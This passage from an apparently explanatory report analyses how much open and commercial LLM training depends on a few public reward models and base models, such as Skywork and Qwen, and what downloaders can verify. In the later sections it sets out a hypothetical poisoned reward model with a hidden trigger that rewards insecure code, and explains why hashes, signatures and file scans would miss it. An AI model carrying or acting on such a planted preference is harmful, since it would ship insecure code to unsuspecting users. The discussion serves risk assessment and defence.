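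Amazon and the Apertus team both used Skywork V2, but Amazon chose the version built on Qwen and Apertus the one built on Llama. Tampering with one of those files would have affected only one of the two projects, but a fault in the 26 million preference pairs used to train both versions could have affected both projects.

The models are much more concentrated when grouped by underlying language model. Qwen is the base for the judges of Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2, for Amazon's Skywork model, and for the Apertus 1.5 judge. The base of the judges for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super is unclear. If they also use Qwen, the effective number of bases is 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or 1.9. If they share another base, it is 3.1.

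This sample is small and not random. It includes only developers that describe their rewards in detail, and NVIDIA made half of the models. Counting only the latest model from each of the five projects raises the effective number of suppliers from 3.1 to 5. The count also weights a research release the same as a model with millions of users, so it doesn't measure how much public use depends on each source.

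### Moving the dependence to general models

Developers who replace a downloaded scalar reward model with a judge usually depend on a general model from Alibaba or OpenAI instead. NVIDIA and the Apertus team used versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, and LLM-jp used gpt-oss-120b.

The same general models may also have influenced Skywork's scalar models. Liu and colleagues list Qwen3-235B-A22B and gpt-oss-120b among the language models that labelled pairs in the final stage. However, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, a month after Skywork first published V2, so its labels may not have affected the original files.

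General models have far more users than reward models. This makes them a more attractive target, but also makes it more likely that someone will notice strange behaviour. The extra users help less with detection if the fault appears only when the model grades answers, because most users never ask it to do that.

Developers can easily inspect a scalar model using OpenAI's method of comparing its scores for text with and without a suspect word. With a judge, they can also read the rubric and any written reasons for a score. But those reasons may not be what determined the score, and the Apertus 1.5 judge outputs only a digit.

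A judge that needs no extra training is easier to replace than a scalar reward model, because a new judge can follow the same grading instructions. Replacing a scalar model requires resetting any length penalty or safety cap that depends on the scale of its scores, and checking that the new model suits the policy being trained.

Training a replacement scalar reward model takes little compute, but matching Skywork's accuracy is difficult. Miao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-8B on the public HelpSteer3 data with a single GPU. A standard design took 7.5 hours to train and scored 67.3% on RM-Bench, while their improved design took 10.8 hours and scored 71.1%. Skywork's V2 model with the same base scored 82.6%.

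Building reward models on less common base models could reduce this dependence. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) changed the base model and improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. A developer who wants a different base may therefore not have to accept a worse one. But much of Skywork's advantage seems to come from its curated data, which other developers can't use.

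### What a downloader can check

A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a developer can confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the published one. Skywork's Hugging Face page also gives an identifier for each revision of its first-series Llama model, so a developer who requests a specific revision won't receive a later replacement by accident. If developers published the hashes of their reward models, outsiders could tell whether Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 used the same one.

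A digital signature links a file or revision to the holder of a particular key. The latest revision on Skywork's page has a "verified" mark, which means Hugging Face has checked its signature. This makes impersonation harder, but a valid signature is no evidence that the publisher's training data was clean.

The page also marks files as "Safe" after scanning them, and the weights are in safetensors, a format that stores numbers without code that could run when the file is opened. These measures protect the developer's computer but can't detect a biased reward model, because the bias is in the weights.

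Provenance is a model's traceable history, including its base model and training data. Skywork names both for its first-series model and links to the training pairs, so outsiders can search them or train a new model on them. For V2, outsiders know the base models and the selection method but can't inspect the curated pairs. Even a complete history wouldn't rule out a fault in the Llama or Qwen base models.

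Many developers probably rely on the publisher's reputation when choosing a model. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users. They commonly chose models from leading technology companies, partly because they believed those companies cleaned their data carefully.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that used flagged models, and found no sign of code that verified where a model came from. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most, and some may check files by hand. The models had been flagged for threats such as hidden code, not biased rewards. Still, the result suggests that these checks protect users less in practice than they could.

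Comparing scores with those of an unrelated reward model tests behaviour more directly. InternLM2-7B-Reward would be a natural choice because its base and most of its data appear to be separate from Skywork's. But it scores only 53.4% on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's best V2 model trained only on the curated pairs scores 84.1%. Most disagreements would therefore probably be ordinary errors by InternLM2, and a developer would have to read many of them to find a planted preference. A strong general judge from another model family would make fewer errors, but it may be harder to establish which models and data it was built from.

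None of these checks would reveal a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a corrupted dataset taught a reward model to prefer insecure code whenever the prompt mentions a certain bank, and the publisher didn't know. The hash would match, the signature would be valid, the file scan would find nothing, and the published history could be accurate. Comparing the model's scores with those of an unrelated reward model would expose the preference only if the developer happened to test prompts about that bank.

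### Large developers' own reward sources

The strongest reason not to be alarmed is that large developers, including DeepSeek, NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI, often train their own reward models. Companies with plenty of user feedback have little reason to depend on a competitor's public reward model, so a corrupted Skywork file would be unlikely to affect most of the assistants people use every day.

Company size doesn't fully predict who uses public checkpoints, though. Amazon, for example, chose Skywork for Rufus-Air. Public checkpoints are useful for research even at large companies, because outsiders can't reproduce training that depends on a private reward model.

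Training a judge in-house also doesn't make it fully independent. NVIDIA's first judges started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, so they could have inherited a fault from them. Of the ten models in the sample, only DeepSeek-V4 clearly used a scorer that its developer had also pretrained.

Small teams that download a trained reward model for their last stage of training are the most exposed to a poisoned checkpoint. They may have no preference data to train a replacement, and no later stage to notice and correct what the policy learned from it.
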